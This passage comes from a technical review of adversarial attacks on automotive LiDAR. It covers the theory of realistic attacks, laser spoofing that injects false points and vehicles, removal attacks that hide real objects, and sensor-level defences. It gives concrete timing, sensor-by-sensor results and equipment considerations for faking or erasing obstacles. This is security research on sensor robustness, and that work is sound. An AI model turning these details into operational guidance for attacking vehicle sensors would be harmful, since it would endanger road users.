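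Two theorems connect the spaces. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. A feature-space attack does not by itself guarantee a problem-space attack, but it does if, for every permitted δ, the attacker has a valid change to the object that produces exactly that δ. Pierazzi and colleagues give images as an example, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. If this condition holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

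Attacks that meet all four constraints can still be strong. Pierazzi and colleagues cut working code out of harmless Android apps and inserted it into malicious ones. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the altered malware evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Generating an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

### The four constraints applied to a roof object

The object that Tu and colleagues optimised to hide a car from LiDAR detectors is a good test of the scheme. Here z is the street scene, and φ is everything between the scene and the detector's input, including the lasers and the beam directions.

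| Constraint | What it means for the roof object |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | Moving the corners of a mesh within a fixed box, and sliding the whole object up to 10 cm across the roof |
| Preserved semantics | The car under the object is still a car, in the same place, and can still drive |
| Plausibility | People who see the car take the object for cargo |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The detector still misses the car after software has filtered the points and grouped them into cells |

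The optimisation enforces the first constraint directly, and the second holds because the car itself does not change. The case for plausibility is weaker. The altered couch and canoe could pass for cargo, and a separate classifier still recognised them, but an optimised blob a metre across does not resemble anything people usually carry. The fourth constraint seems easier to meet with a solid object than with shifted points, because the object's surface returns clusters of neighbouring points, so a filter for stray points should remove few of them.

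The formal definition of the fourth constraint needs adjusting for LiDAR. Pierazzi and colleagues require that preprocessing leave the altered object unchanged. But a point filter works on the scan rather than the object, and it changes benign scans too. A more useful condition is that the attack still succeeds after filtering.

Side effects are easy to find in this example. Moving one corner of the mesh tilts every triangle that meets there and changes the distance measured by every ray that hits them. The object also blocks whatever is behind it. The attacker therefore cannot produce an arbitrary δ, so the sufficient condition fails. The search is still easier than it is for malware. Guesmi and Shafique describe a differentiable LiDAR renderer, a simulated sensor that lets software calculate how a small change to a shape alters the resulting points. An attacker can use such a renderer to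 follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the object.

Whether per-point perturbations are legitimate depends on what Z contains. If Z is a set of data files, moving any point anywhere is an available transformation, so the sufficient condition holds almost trivially. But if Z is a set of street scenes, most per-point perturbations don't correspond to any scene. Much of the disagreement about these attacks comes from not stating which Z is meant.

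*OBJVanish* (2025) divides attacks on LiDAR detectors into spoofing, direct changes to point coordinates, and adversarial objects. In Pierazzi and colleagues' formal scheme, adversarial objects change the problem-space object z, while direct changes to coordinates bypass the feature mapping φ. Spoofing fits the scheme if the problem space Z includes the light that reaches the sensor. Tampering with the sensor or its calibration changes φ itself, which the scheme treats as fixed.

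### Imperceptibility when nobody looks

People look at photographs, so it makes some sense to ask whether they would notice a change to one. But no one inspects a car's point cloud while the car is driving, so an attacker gains nothing at that moment by keeping the points looking natural to the human eye.

The usual distances are poor measures of what people notice. *Eidos* (2024) reports that existing definitions of imperceptibility for point clouds capture different aspects of a change, and that optimising for just one often produces visible changes. Conversely, Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding an image sideways by one pixel is subtle to people but large by any of the usual norms. Slightly rotating a whole point cloud also moves distant points a long way while leaving the scene looking much the same.

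Anyone who might notice an attack is in the street and sees the attacker's equipment or object, not the points. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han et al., 2022) rates attacks by whether the victim can notice the device or its signal, and separately by whether attackers have to expose themselves. A laser aimed at a LiDAR scores well on the first measure because its light is hard to notice, but badly on the second because someone has to operate it. A reshaped or placed object is noticeable, but the attacker doesn't have to be there. The distance between two point clouds measures neither how noticeable an attack is nor whether it exposes the attacker.

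The size of a change can still matter when software checks the scan, because an automatic check could hardly flag a shift within the sensor's ordinary noise. This could justify a limit on perturbation size, but the limit would have to be based on the noise for each ray and would not allow points to move sideways. Poisoning is another exception, because people often label training scans by hand and may notice one that looks wrong.

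Researchers also use human judgement to establish the correct answer, but this can mislead them, because for a vehicle the correct answer has to be based on what is actually on the road. If a laser injects points that form a perfect copy of a car where the road is empty, a person who looks only at the scan will also see a car. If that person's judgement sets the correct answer, the detector has made no mistake and the attack does not count, even though it is the most dangerous kind of fake.

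### Whether anyone would attack this way

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a perturbed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping and borders. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. In the paper's depth-sensor example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that scans its owner's face can show the phone anything.

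Many papers motivate small perturbations with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Such an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers have to plan for missed signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down.

The roof object is open to the same objection. An ordinary couch hid almost a quarter of cars from one detector. The optimised shape hid many more, but the attacker needs access to a similar detector and a custom-made object. In the extreme case, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Any defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees on this point. He argues that an attacker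 cares less about the number of errors than about whether they are easy to find and repeat, and that the right balance between ordinary and adversarial accuracy depends on how often attackers are likely to appear.

In slides for a 2023 talk on their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data, and those they examined among the rest used decades-old tricks.

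In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the number of queries was a poor guide to the effort involved. Of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

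This evidence concerns web pages and spam, where attackers are numerous and defenders keep records. It supports few conclusions about LiDAR, and an attack that nobody recognised would not appear in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Recent papers disagree about how much an attacker's lack of gradient access matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks a powerful research tool but not a practical threat in network intrusion detection, because outsiders can neither inspect nor query the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by noting that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same search without the gradient.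 But a random search needs feedback on each attempt, and a roadside attacker gets little.

A survey of 271 people who work with AI, about 9% of them in the car industry or its suppliers, gives some idea of how often outsiders have the access that papers assume (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs to their model and see inside it, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could also see inside it. Most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants allowed a number in that range, and others allowed fewer or set no limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, though every threat model they studied occurs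 in practice.

LiDAR doesn't fit these categories well. Anyone beside the road can send light into the sensor, but they get no output back. The closest match is the 7.4% of participants who let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs. An attacker in that position has to prepare the attack on another model and hope it transfers, and Xiang and colleagues' shifted points rarely transferred.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the economic argument into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model is no worse under attack than otherwise, and all errors cost the same, then robustness breaks even at

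z = A·p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If one input in a million is an attack, the robust model can lose only about 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors under attack may do far more harm than ordinary ones. If each does a thousand times as much harm, their equation allows a loss of about 0.1 points at the same attack rate. The argument therefore depends on how often attacks happen and how much worse they are than ordinary mistakes, and nobody has measured either for LiDAR. Carlini and colleagues also note that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

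### What an unrealistic attack can establish

Carlini and colleagues agree that limits on a norm do not match real threats well. Their paper shares an author, Goodfellow, with Gilmer and colleagues'. They still defend tests that use such limits, because security is only one reason to run them. Another is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a search for the worst case may find one. A third reason is to measure how far a model's processing differs from a person's.

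They also make a stronger claim, that a model which fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Whether this follows depends on how the changes in the test relate to the changes that a real attacker can make:

| Relation between the two sets | If an attack in the test succeeds | If no attack in the test can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The test includes every real change | A real attack may or may not exist | No real attack exists |
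| Every change in the test is real | A real attack exists | Other real attacks may exist |
| The two sets partly overlap | A real attack exists if that particular change is possible | Other real attacks may exist |

For image files, the second row is often right, since someone who can upload a file can make any small change to it. Per-point perturbations of a LiDAR scan belong in the third row. The test set includes sideways movements that no change in an echo's timing can produce, but it leaves out a roof object or a false car because both lie far outside any small norm bound. Enlarging ε to cover them would not help, because changes that large can turn one object into another, so the correct answer is no longer fixed. The claim may still be true of many LiDAR networks, but only experiments with realistic changes can show it.

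A result in the right-hand column is also hard to establish, since failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a mathematical proof that no change within a given norm bound can alter the model's answer. But *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness research, argues that this research is not aligned with the security of models and may even harm it. For LiDAR, such a proof would cover only the real attacks that stay within the bound.

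An unrealistic attack is conclusive evidence against a claim of robustness to the same set of changes. If a defence is supposed to withstand point shifts up to some ε, one digital counterexample within that limit refutes the claim, even if nobody could build the result. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker in such a test must know how the defence works, because methods rarely stay secret. The 100% success rate against PointNet likewise shows that small changes to the points can control the network's output, whether or not a roadside attacker could make them.

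Unrealistic attacks can also be used to train models to resist realistic ones, and they are much faster to generate. In a malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a standard feature-space attack took 0.002 seconds per example and a realistic one took 45 seconds. They trained models on unrealistic examples and then attacked them with realistic ones. The training protected effectively in detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It helped a little in classifying text and brought almost no benefit in detecting malware, however many examples they added. The unrealistic examples helped where they changed the data in roughly the same direction as the realistic ones and by about as much. In the malware experiment, they differed from the realistic examples in both direction and size of change.

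Results on point clouds, which Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test, suggest similar limits. Lou and colleagues took a PointNet trained against moved points and fooled it almost every time by bending the surface instead. Tu and colleagues got much better protection by training on random objects placed on vehicle roofs, which resemble the attack.

Several researchers on both sides now want tests that are closer to real use. In the slides *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini describes the field as already very good at generating adversarial examples and proposes attacking real systems under realistic threat models next. In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues ask for better benchmark threat models but keep "lab" threat models as a separate way to study what models can do. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which covers image attacks that change as little as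 a single pixel, finds that most of that work still uses datasets with little realism. For LiDAR, a realistic threat model depends on measurements of how lasers, radio signals and objects can change the point cloud.

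## Placing chosen points with a laser

A LiDAR's photodetector responds to light of the right wavelength from any source. If a pulse from another laser arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo, and is stronger than the true echo, the sensor calculates a distance from the pulse's arrival time and outputs a false point. But to put the point somewhere useful, the attacker usually has to fire before the victim's pulse arrives, so they must predict when it will arrive.

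### Reacting to a pulse and predicting it

Suppose the victim's sensor fires at time t₀ and the attacker's laser is D metres away. A false point at distance d requires light that reaches the sensor at t₀ + 2d/c. That light takes D/c to get there, so it has to leave the attacker's laser at

t = t₀ + (2d − D)/c

A pulse that the victim fires at t₀ reaches an attacker at distance D at t₀ + D/c. If the attacker's device transmits only after detecting the pulse, the nearest false point it can make is at its own distance, d = D. For a device 10 m away to make a point at 5 m, its light has to leave at t₀, 33 nanoseconds before the victim's pulse arrives.

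The earliest laser attack of this kind, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, used a relay that detects the victim's pulse and sends light back after a delay. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack could inject at least 200 points and create a fake object. But the object always appeared directly behind the relay, because a scanning sensor's pulses reach the relay only when the beam points at it, so the attacker's own equipment was always the nearer obstacle.

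A synchronised attack removes both limits. The Velodyne VLP-16, the target of nearly all the early work, fires its 16 lasers one at a time, about 2.3 microseconds apart, and repeats the sequence every 55 microseconds as it turns. A device that detects one pulse can calculate the sensor's place in this sequence and the timing of every later pulse. A strong beam also reaches the photodetector when the sensor is pointed somewhat to one side of the beam's source, although less light gets in at wider angles.

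The attacker can then position the false point by changing the delay. A change of a few nanoseconds moves the point nearer or farther, 2.3 microseconds moves it to a different vertical angle, and 55 microseconds moves it to a different horizontal angle. The point must lie on one of the sensor's rays, but the attacker can choose which ray and how far along it. Sato and colleagues use the term "chosen-pattern injection" for the ability to produce a pattern picked beforehand. Researchers assumed this ability in several well-known attacks before anyone had measured it.

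### From ten points to a false vehicle

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the predictive version in 2017. The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) describes false points that appeared closer to a VLP-16 than the device producing them was. The device produced at most ten points, in a single horizontal line, far too few to resemble a car.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number of false points to about 100, spread over all 16 vertical angles and 8° horizontally. About 60 of these appeared reliably. To test whether a self-driving system would react, they added false points recorded in the laboratory to scans recorded on the road and ran the combined scans through the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They tried Shin and colleagues' patterns,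 their own patterns at 100 angles around the car, and 100 computer-generated random patterns of 160 points each, but none made the software detect a false obstacle.

They then searched for a pattern that would exploit the neural network, a method they named Adv-LiDAR. In slightly simplified notation, it solves

minimise L(x ⊕ t′), subject to t′ = Φ(T′) and T′ ∈ A

Here T′ is a cloud of false points, and the capability set A contains the clouds that the laser can produce. The function Φ converts points into input features for Apollo's network, giving t′ for the false points and x for the genuine scan, and ⊕ merges the two. The loss L falls as the network becomes more confident that there is an obstacle at the target position. In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, this is a problem-space attack, because A defines the available transformations and Φ is the feature mapping.

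The set of changes an attacker can make is much smaller than the space of per-point perturbations. Cao and colleagues started from a recorded cloud of 20, 40 or 60 false points and optimised three numbers instead of thousands: the cloud's rotation around the sensor, its shift towards or away from the sensor, and the scaling of its heights.

Apollo needs a merging function because its network never receives individual points. The software divides the surroundings into a grid of 512 × 512 cells and keeps a few statistics for each. If a cell has n genuine points with mean height h and the attacker adds m points with mean height g, the merged cell has

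count = n + m

mean height = (n·h + m·g) / (n + m)

and its maximum height is the larger of the two maxima. For example, two false points at 1.2 m in a cell with ten road points at height zero raise the mean height to only 0.2 m, but the maximum to 1.2 m. The false points thus borrow support from genuine ones. In one successful attack, 20 false points led Apollo to report an obstacle made of 283 points, most of them reflections from the road.

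Ordinary optimisation often got stuck, so the team restarted it from many positions. This raised average success over 300 road scans from 18.9% to 43.3%, and success reached about 75% with 60 points. The pattern did not have to be exact. The 60-point attack still worked 90% of the time when the team recorded new false points with the same equipment and applied the same adjustments.

These figures come from merging false points recorded indoors with a 16-laser sensor into road scans from a 64-laser sensor. Nobody aimed a laser at a moving car. The merging function also adds false points without deleting the genuine ones they would replace, although with 60 points this probably makes little difference. The attacker needed full knowledge of the network.

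Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, removed that last requirement. They asked why 60 points could pass for a nearby car when a real one returns about 2,000 in the KITTI driving scans. A real car can return only a few points if it is far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, and a detector has to learn to recognise such cars. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, where nothing hid the rest of the car. Three detectors of different designs still found all 100. They also found all 100 cars moved there from more than 30 m away, even though a solid car at close range could not return so few points.

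An attacker can therefore copy the points of a half-hidden car without knowing anything about the network. By then the team could inject up to 200 points across 10°. They took some patterns from KITTI and generated others by tracing rays onto a 3D model of a car. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, whereas 20 optimised Adv-LiDAR patterns that fooled Apollo all failed on the other two detectors. Most tests were digital. They aligned each point to a laser ray and used no more points than the equipment could inject. The physical tests were preliminary.

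The 200 points became a standard assumption in later work, including attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion. Yet the experiments behind this assumption used one sensor and did not measure how accurately a laser could reproduce a chosen shape.

### Nine sensors on the test bench

Sato and colleagues tested three older LiDARs and six newer ones, released between 2019 and 2021. Indoors, they pointed each sensor at a wall 5 m away and used brightness to count the false points. On a scale of 0 to 255, the wall usually measured below 70 and the attack laser above 200. This difference made the false points easy to count, but it also made them stand out from genuine points in the intensity data.

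Equipment with more accurate timing and a beam that barely spread injected 6,523 points into the VLP-16 across 82.7° and controlled 98.5% of the sensor's measurements in that sector. Earlier equipment had injected fewer than 4,000 points indoors and fewer than 1,000 from 10 m away in daylight. The new equipment injected 6,514 from 10 m in daylight, so the earlier drop was probably caused by the beam spreading rather than by sunlight. The longest distance in these injection measurements was 10 m.

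The team could also draw recognisable shapes, including lettering, a person and a car. They found two kinds of error. Within a frame, each point missed its intended distance by about 10 cm. Between frames, the whole pattern moved together by about 35 cm. These correspond to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. Sato and colleagues model the position of a false point as

x′ = x + (δ_rand + δ_inner + δ_inter)·u

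where x is the intended position, u is the direction of the ray, and δ_inner and δ_inter are the two errors, with standard deviations of 10 and 35 cm. The term δ_rand is zero for the VLP-16 and covers sensors that fire at irregular times. All three errors lie along the ray, as the sensor's geometry requires. An earlier model had also scattered points sideways and upwards, which made attacks look less successful than they were.

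If the errors in successive frames are independent, a stationary fake car would seem to jump about half a metre (0.35 × √2) from one frame to the next. This would not affect a detector that processes one frame at a time, but it might affect a tracker.

### A whole car needs no adversarial pattern

Cao and colleagues optimised their pattern because they had too few points for a car, whereas Sato and colleagues had more than enough. The figure of 2,000 points for a nearby car, spread over about 15°, comes from KITTI's 64-laser sensor. A VLP-16 has rows 2° apart, so a car 1.5 m high at a range of 6 m spans about seven of them, and each row takes about 75 measurements across 15°. It would therefore receive roughly 500 points from the car, less than a tenth of what Sato and colleagues' laser could inject.

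An attacker with that much control can put the shape of a car into the scan, and a good detector should report a car. The attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in the neural network, and making the network robust to small perturbations would not help, because the measurement itself is wrong.

Injecting more points also weakens defences that depend on the spoofer's limits. CARLO, a check proposed by Sun and colleagues, looks for empty space inside a detected car and for laser rays that passed through it. Many rays do so when there are 200 or fewer false points, and CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. A denser pattern would leave few gaps, so Sato and colleagues argue that the check could fail against a spoofer as strong as theirs, though only on a sensor that permits chosen-pattern injection.

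The pattern does not have to look like an object either. *D-SLAMSpoof* uses false walls to disturb localisation, in which software estimates the vehicle's movement by matching each scan to earlier ones. A false wall that keeps moving towards or away from the sensor pulls the match consistently in one direction, unless it moves so far between scans that the software rejects it. In simulations on three urban courses, a stationary curved wall caused an error of at least 3 m in 22.8% of trials, while moving flat or corner-shaped walls did so in 87.2%. In an indoor test with a real laser and a VLP-16, the rate was close to 100% for three localisation programs. The 100 trials per program reprocessed recorded sensor data with different random starting values, so they were not 100 separate laser attacks.

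This attack tolerates more error than one that injects a detailed shape. The wall moves through tens of metres, so errors of 10 or even 35 cm hardly matter. However, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* argues that injection is hard to sustain against moving platforms because it needs precise aiming and constant contact with the sensor. Sato and colleagues left attacks on moving vehicles to later work, but the equipment in *D-SLAMSpoof* could follow a moving sensor.

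### Three features that break the pattern

Sato and colleagues could choose a pattern freely on only one of the nine sensors, the VLP-16. They report the number of injected points for seven:

| Sensor | What prevents a free choice of pattern | Points injected | Distance error from random timing (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Nothing | 6,523 | none |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | none |
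| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing; fires 32 lasers at once | 28 | 33.3 m |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | 1.5 m |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 26.0 m |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | 7.5 m |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | none |

The counts do not all measure the same ability. On the two Velodyne sensors, the team used a synchronised attack. On the others, it could only send rapid, unsynchronised pulses, so most of the points landed at distances it had not chosen. The remaining two sensors, the Velodyne VLS-128 and the Leddar Pixell, also prevent an attacker from placing points in any pattern they choose, because the VLS-128 fires eight lasers at once and the Pixell uses random timing.

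With *simultaneous firing*, a sensor measures several rays at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receiving channels, so one false pulse gives the same distance on every ray being measured at that moment. Points always moved in pairs on the VLP-32c and in whole columns of 32 on the OS1-32. This prevents the attacker from creating fine detail but not false objects, since the attacker can inject at least as many points as without simultaneous firing. Manufacturers seem to have used simultaneous firing to measure more points, not to stop attackers.

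*Timing randomisation* makes it harder for the attacker to predict when the sensor will fire. If a sensor fires up to Δt earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point moves by up to c·Δt/2. The Helios varies its timing least among the five sensors that have this feature, but its false points still scatter by 1.5 m, about a third of the length of a car. On the Horizon, the scatter is 26 m, and the outline of the room disappeared. The L515 is an indoor sensor with a range of 9 m, so random delays probably moved most of its false points out of range.

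The tiny count on the OS1-32 has another cause. Its lasers work at 865 nm and the attack laser at 905 nm, and the team could not buy a strong enough 865 nm laser. This protection would disappear if such lasers became common. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, 860 nm, but it has no filter to block other wavelengths, so the 905 nm laser still affected it.

*Pulse fingerprinting* lets a sensor recognise its own light. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, apparently with a coded interval between them, and ignores echoes that do not match. Random pulses sometimes have the right spacing, which would explain the 113 false points. Codes with more pulses would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total light. Dividing that light among N pulses makes each 1/N as strong and reduces the range to about 1/√N of its original value, so four pulses would halve the range.

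Breaking the pattern does not always prevent a false detection. Sato and colleagues simulated a fake vehicle at 15 distances up to 14 m ahead, using the errors they had measured. With the VLP-16's errors, five detectors trained on KITTI found the vehicle in 80% to 100% of cases. With the random timing of the newer sensors, the detectors' average rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

The training data made an even larger difference. The same detector design, PointPillars, found the scattered vehicle in 10% of cases when trained for Apollo, 16% when trained on scans from the robotaxi company Waymo, and 100% when trained on nuScenes, another public set of driving scans. The nuScenes version also recognised a car from ten randomly chosen points. These figures may be inflated because any overlap between the reported box and the target position counted as a success.

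Fingerprinting did less to prevent false detections. The team assumed that an attacker could get a random 100 points of a chosen car pattern past the XT32's check, and limiting the attack to those points lowered its average success rate by only 3%. They inferred this from the number of points that got through, without drawing a partial car on the real sensor. They recommend timing randomisation as the best value for manufacturers because it reduces neither eye safety nor range.

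### A digital budget in centimetres

The VLP-16 gives an attacker the most control of any sensor in the study, so it is the best case for reproducing a digital attack with a laser. Xiang and colleagues' per-point attack had an average L2 distance of 0.30 over 1,024 points. On a car 4 m long, one unit of that distance is about 2 m, so each point moves 1.9 cm if all of them move equally. Typically 1.1 cm of this is along the beam, the only part the laser can reproduce.

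| Quantity | On a 4 m car | As a change in echo timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shift per point in the digital attack | 1.9 cm | 0.13 ns |
| Part of that shift along the beam | 1.1 cm | 0.07 ns |
| Ordinary noise of a LiDAR on solid surfaces | 0.8 to 2 cm | 0.05 to 0.13 ns |
| Laser's error on each point within a frame | 10 cm | 0.67 ns |
| Movement of the whole pattern between frames | 35 cm | 2.3 ns |

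The laser's error on each point is about nine times the shift it would have to produce. In the units of the digital attack, an error of 10 cm is 0.05 per point, which gives an L2 distance of 0.05 × √1024 = 1.6 over the whole car, more than five times the entire perturbation. Errors of this size might confuse a classifier, but the attacker could not choose the result. The 35 cm movement matters less here because it shifts the car without changing its shape.

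Even perfect laser timing would not completely solve the problem, because the sensor's own noise is about as large as the required 1.1 cm shift. Timing randomisation makes such precise placement hopeless, since the 1.5 m error on the Helios is more than a hundred times that shift.

This does not rule out every adversarial pattern. Some points can move much farther than the average, and large movements are easier for a laser to reproduce. The single point in Tan and Kotthaus's attack on PointNet would move about 1.7 m on the same car, far more than the laser's error. The attack would work only if a suitable movement existed along one of the rays, and software that removes stray points might delete the result. A smooth dent several centimetres deep might also remain recognisable, because the errors on individual points, if independent, average out to about 1 cm over 100 points. However, PointNet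 does not average over the points, so this might not help an attack on it. Nobody seems to have tested either idea with a real laser.

Vehicle-like patterns tolerate the error much better. When Sun and colleagues added random shifts averaging around 10 cm to their false cars, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. A laser can therefore reproduce the outline of a car on a VLP-16 well enough to fool a detector, but not the centimetre-scale changes of a per-point attack.

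### Newer sensors

Manufacturers' fingerprints were meant to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and some researchers are now designing them against attackers. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, argue that a fingerprint based on timing alone is too weak, because a flood of pulses will contain some pairs with the right interval. Their prototype sensor is designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. It accepts a pair of echoes only if

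|Δt_measured − Δt_sent| ≤ τ and |r_measured − r_sent| ≤ ε

where Δt is the interval between the pulses, r is the ratio of their strengths, and τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same surface, so they lose the same share of their light and the ratio survives.

In a test with a person standing 40 m away, 73% of the measurements made under a flood of laser pulses were correct with the new check, and none were correct without it. The result is preliminary because the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. The test also used high-frequency removal, an attack that erases points rather than drawing a shape. Placing chosen points should be even harder, since the attacker would have to match the fingerprint on particular rays, not just somewhere in the scan.

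Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relays would need a separate defence. A relay that faithfully copies the victim's pulses would also copy the interval and the strength ratio. Random firing times do not stop it, because it responds to each pulse it receives. Relaying, the oldest attack, may therefore still work after defences have stopped the more precise ones, but it still cannot make an object appear closer to the sensor than the relay itself.

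Frequency-modulated LiDAR shines continuously instead of sending pulses, and the frequency of its light rises at a steady rate γ. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing light has moved to a higher frequency. The sensor mixes the echo with the outgoing light and measures the difference in frequency, f = γ·τ, where τ is the travel time. The distance is c·τ/2, as before. A false signal has to match the frequency of the victim's laser very closely, and even two lasers of the same model can differ by too much. Ordinary pulses from another laser have almost no effect unless they are strong enough to damage the detector.

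Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022), in *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption*, simulated an attacker who measures the victim's light and tunes a second laser to match it. For a sensor with a range of 150 m, a false signal must arrive within a microsecond to count as an echo, but tuning took 1.4 microseconds. The attacker therefore stored the settings and used them when the beam next came round. This made an object at 60 m appear to be at 90 m.

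Rezaei and colleagues put the precision of that placement at 26.7 m, more than six times the length of a 4 m car. The sensor's narrow beam also faces the attacker for only one measurement in each frame, so their attacker could falsify a distance but not create the shape of a car. Their proposed defence, which works like timing randomisation, changes the sensor's rate γ at random from frame to frame. In the simulation, a change of 20% spread the false signal out so much that it no longer registered as a distance.

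All of this rests on simulation, partly because in 2022 the team could not buy a frequency-modulated LiDAR with a steered beam. Such sensors measure an object's speed directly, according to an undated trade article, Lightwave's *FMCW LiDAR sensing technology finds utility in the automotive, robotics and industrial*, so a convincing false point might need a plausible speed as well as a distance. Sato and colleagues did not test any frequency-modulated sensors or the private designs that robotaxi companies such as Waymo build.

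## Erasing objects with light, radio interference and reflecting surfaces

Hiding a real car can be much easier than creating a false one. To create a false car, a laser has to put enough points in the right places, but to hide a real one, it only has to stop the car's points from appearing where the car is, wherever they end up. In the nine-sensor study by Sato and colleagues, the laser injected only 321 false points into the Intel RealSense L515, an indoor sensor with random firing times, but removed about 206,000 genuine ones. Random timing can throw points out of range, which ruins an injection but still hides the object.

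### Pushing points out of the way

In 2017, Shin and colleagues removed points by blinding the photodetector with a strong, steady laser. This hid a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly ten times the average power of later pulsed attacks.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues relied on timing instead in *You Can't See Me* (2023). Most LiDARs discard any reading below a minimum distance, because very short flight times are unreliable. The attacker synchronises a laser with the sensor so that its pulse arrives almost as soon as the sensor fires. The sensor calculates a distance below its minimum and deletes the point, and the weaker true echo that arrives later never appears in the scan. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian.

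This attack needs much less precise timing than drawing a shape does. On a sensor with a minimum range of 1 m, such as the Velodyne VLP-16, the false pulse can arrive at any time in the first 6.7 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, a window about 50 times the 0.13-nanosecond shift that the digital per-point attack on a car would require. The attacker still has to predict when the sensor will fire, so timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting both stop the attack. It also fails on a sensor with no minimum range, such as the Hesai XT32.

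Sato and colleagues avoided the need for prediction with an asynchronised attack that they call high-frequency removal. The laser sends pulses faster than the sensor does, so at least one arrives during every measurement, whenever the sensor happens to fire. If the pulses are a time T apart, the false distance is equally likely to take any value in a range set by T:

d_false ~ U(0, c·T/2)

With one microsecond between pulses, the points scatter over 150 m along their rays. Each point has a 4/150 chance, or about 3%, of landing within 2 m of the car's true distance on either side. A VLP-16 would receive roughly 500 points from a nearby car, and if the attack reached every ray, only about 13 of them would stay within that range.

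The table gives the number of points each method removed and, in brackets, the share removed within the angle that the laser affected.

| Sensor | Synchronised removal | High-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 6,621 (96.9%) | 5,358 (78.1%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 9,711 (82.9%) | 8,778 (72.2%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Not possible | 28 (43.8%) |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | Not possible | 4,108 (24.8%) |
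| Livox Horizon | Not possible | about 19,200 (79.9%) |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Not possible | about 206,000 (91.3%) |
| Hesai XT32 | Not possible | 113 (2.1%) |

The low share on the Helios comes mainly from its very tall field of view. In the centre of that field, where a vehicle would appear, the attack worked about as well as on other sensors. The OS1-32 again benefited from its unusual wavelength. Of the two features that stop synchronised attacks, only the XT32's fingerprint also did much against high-frequency removal.

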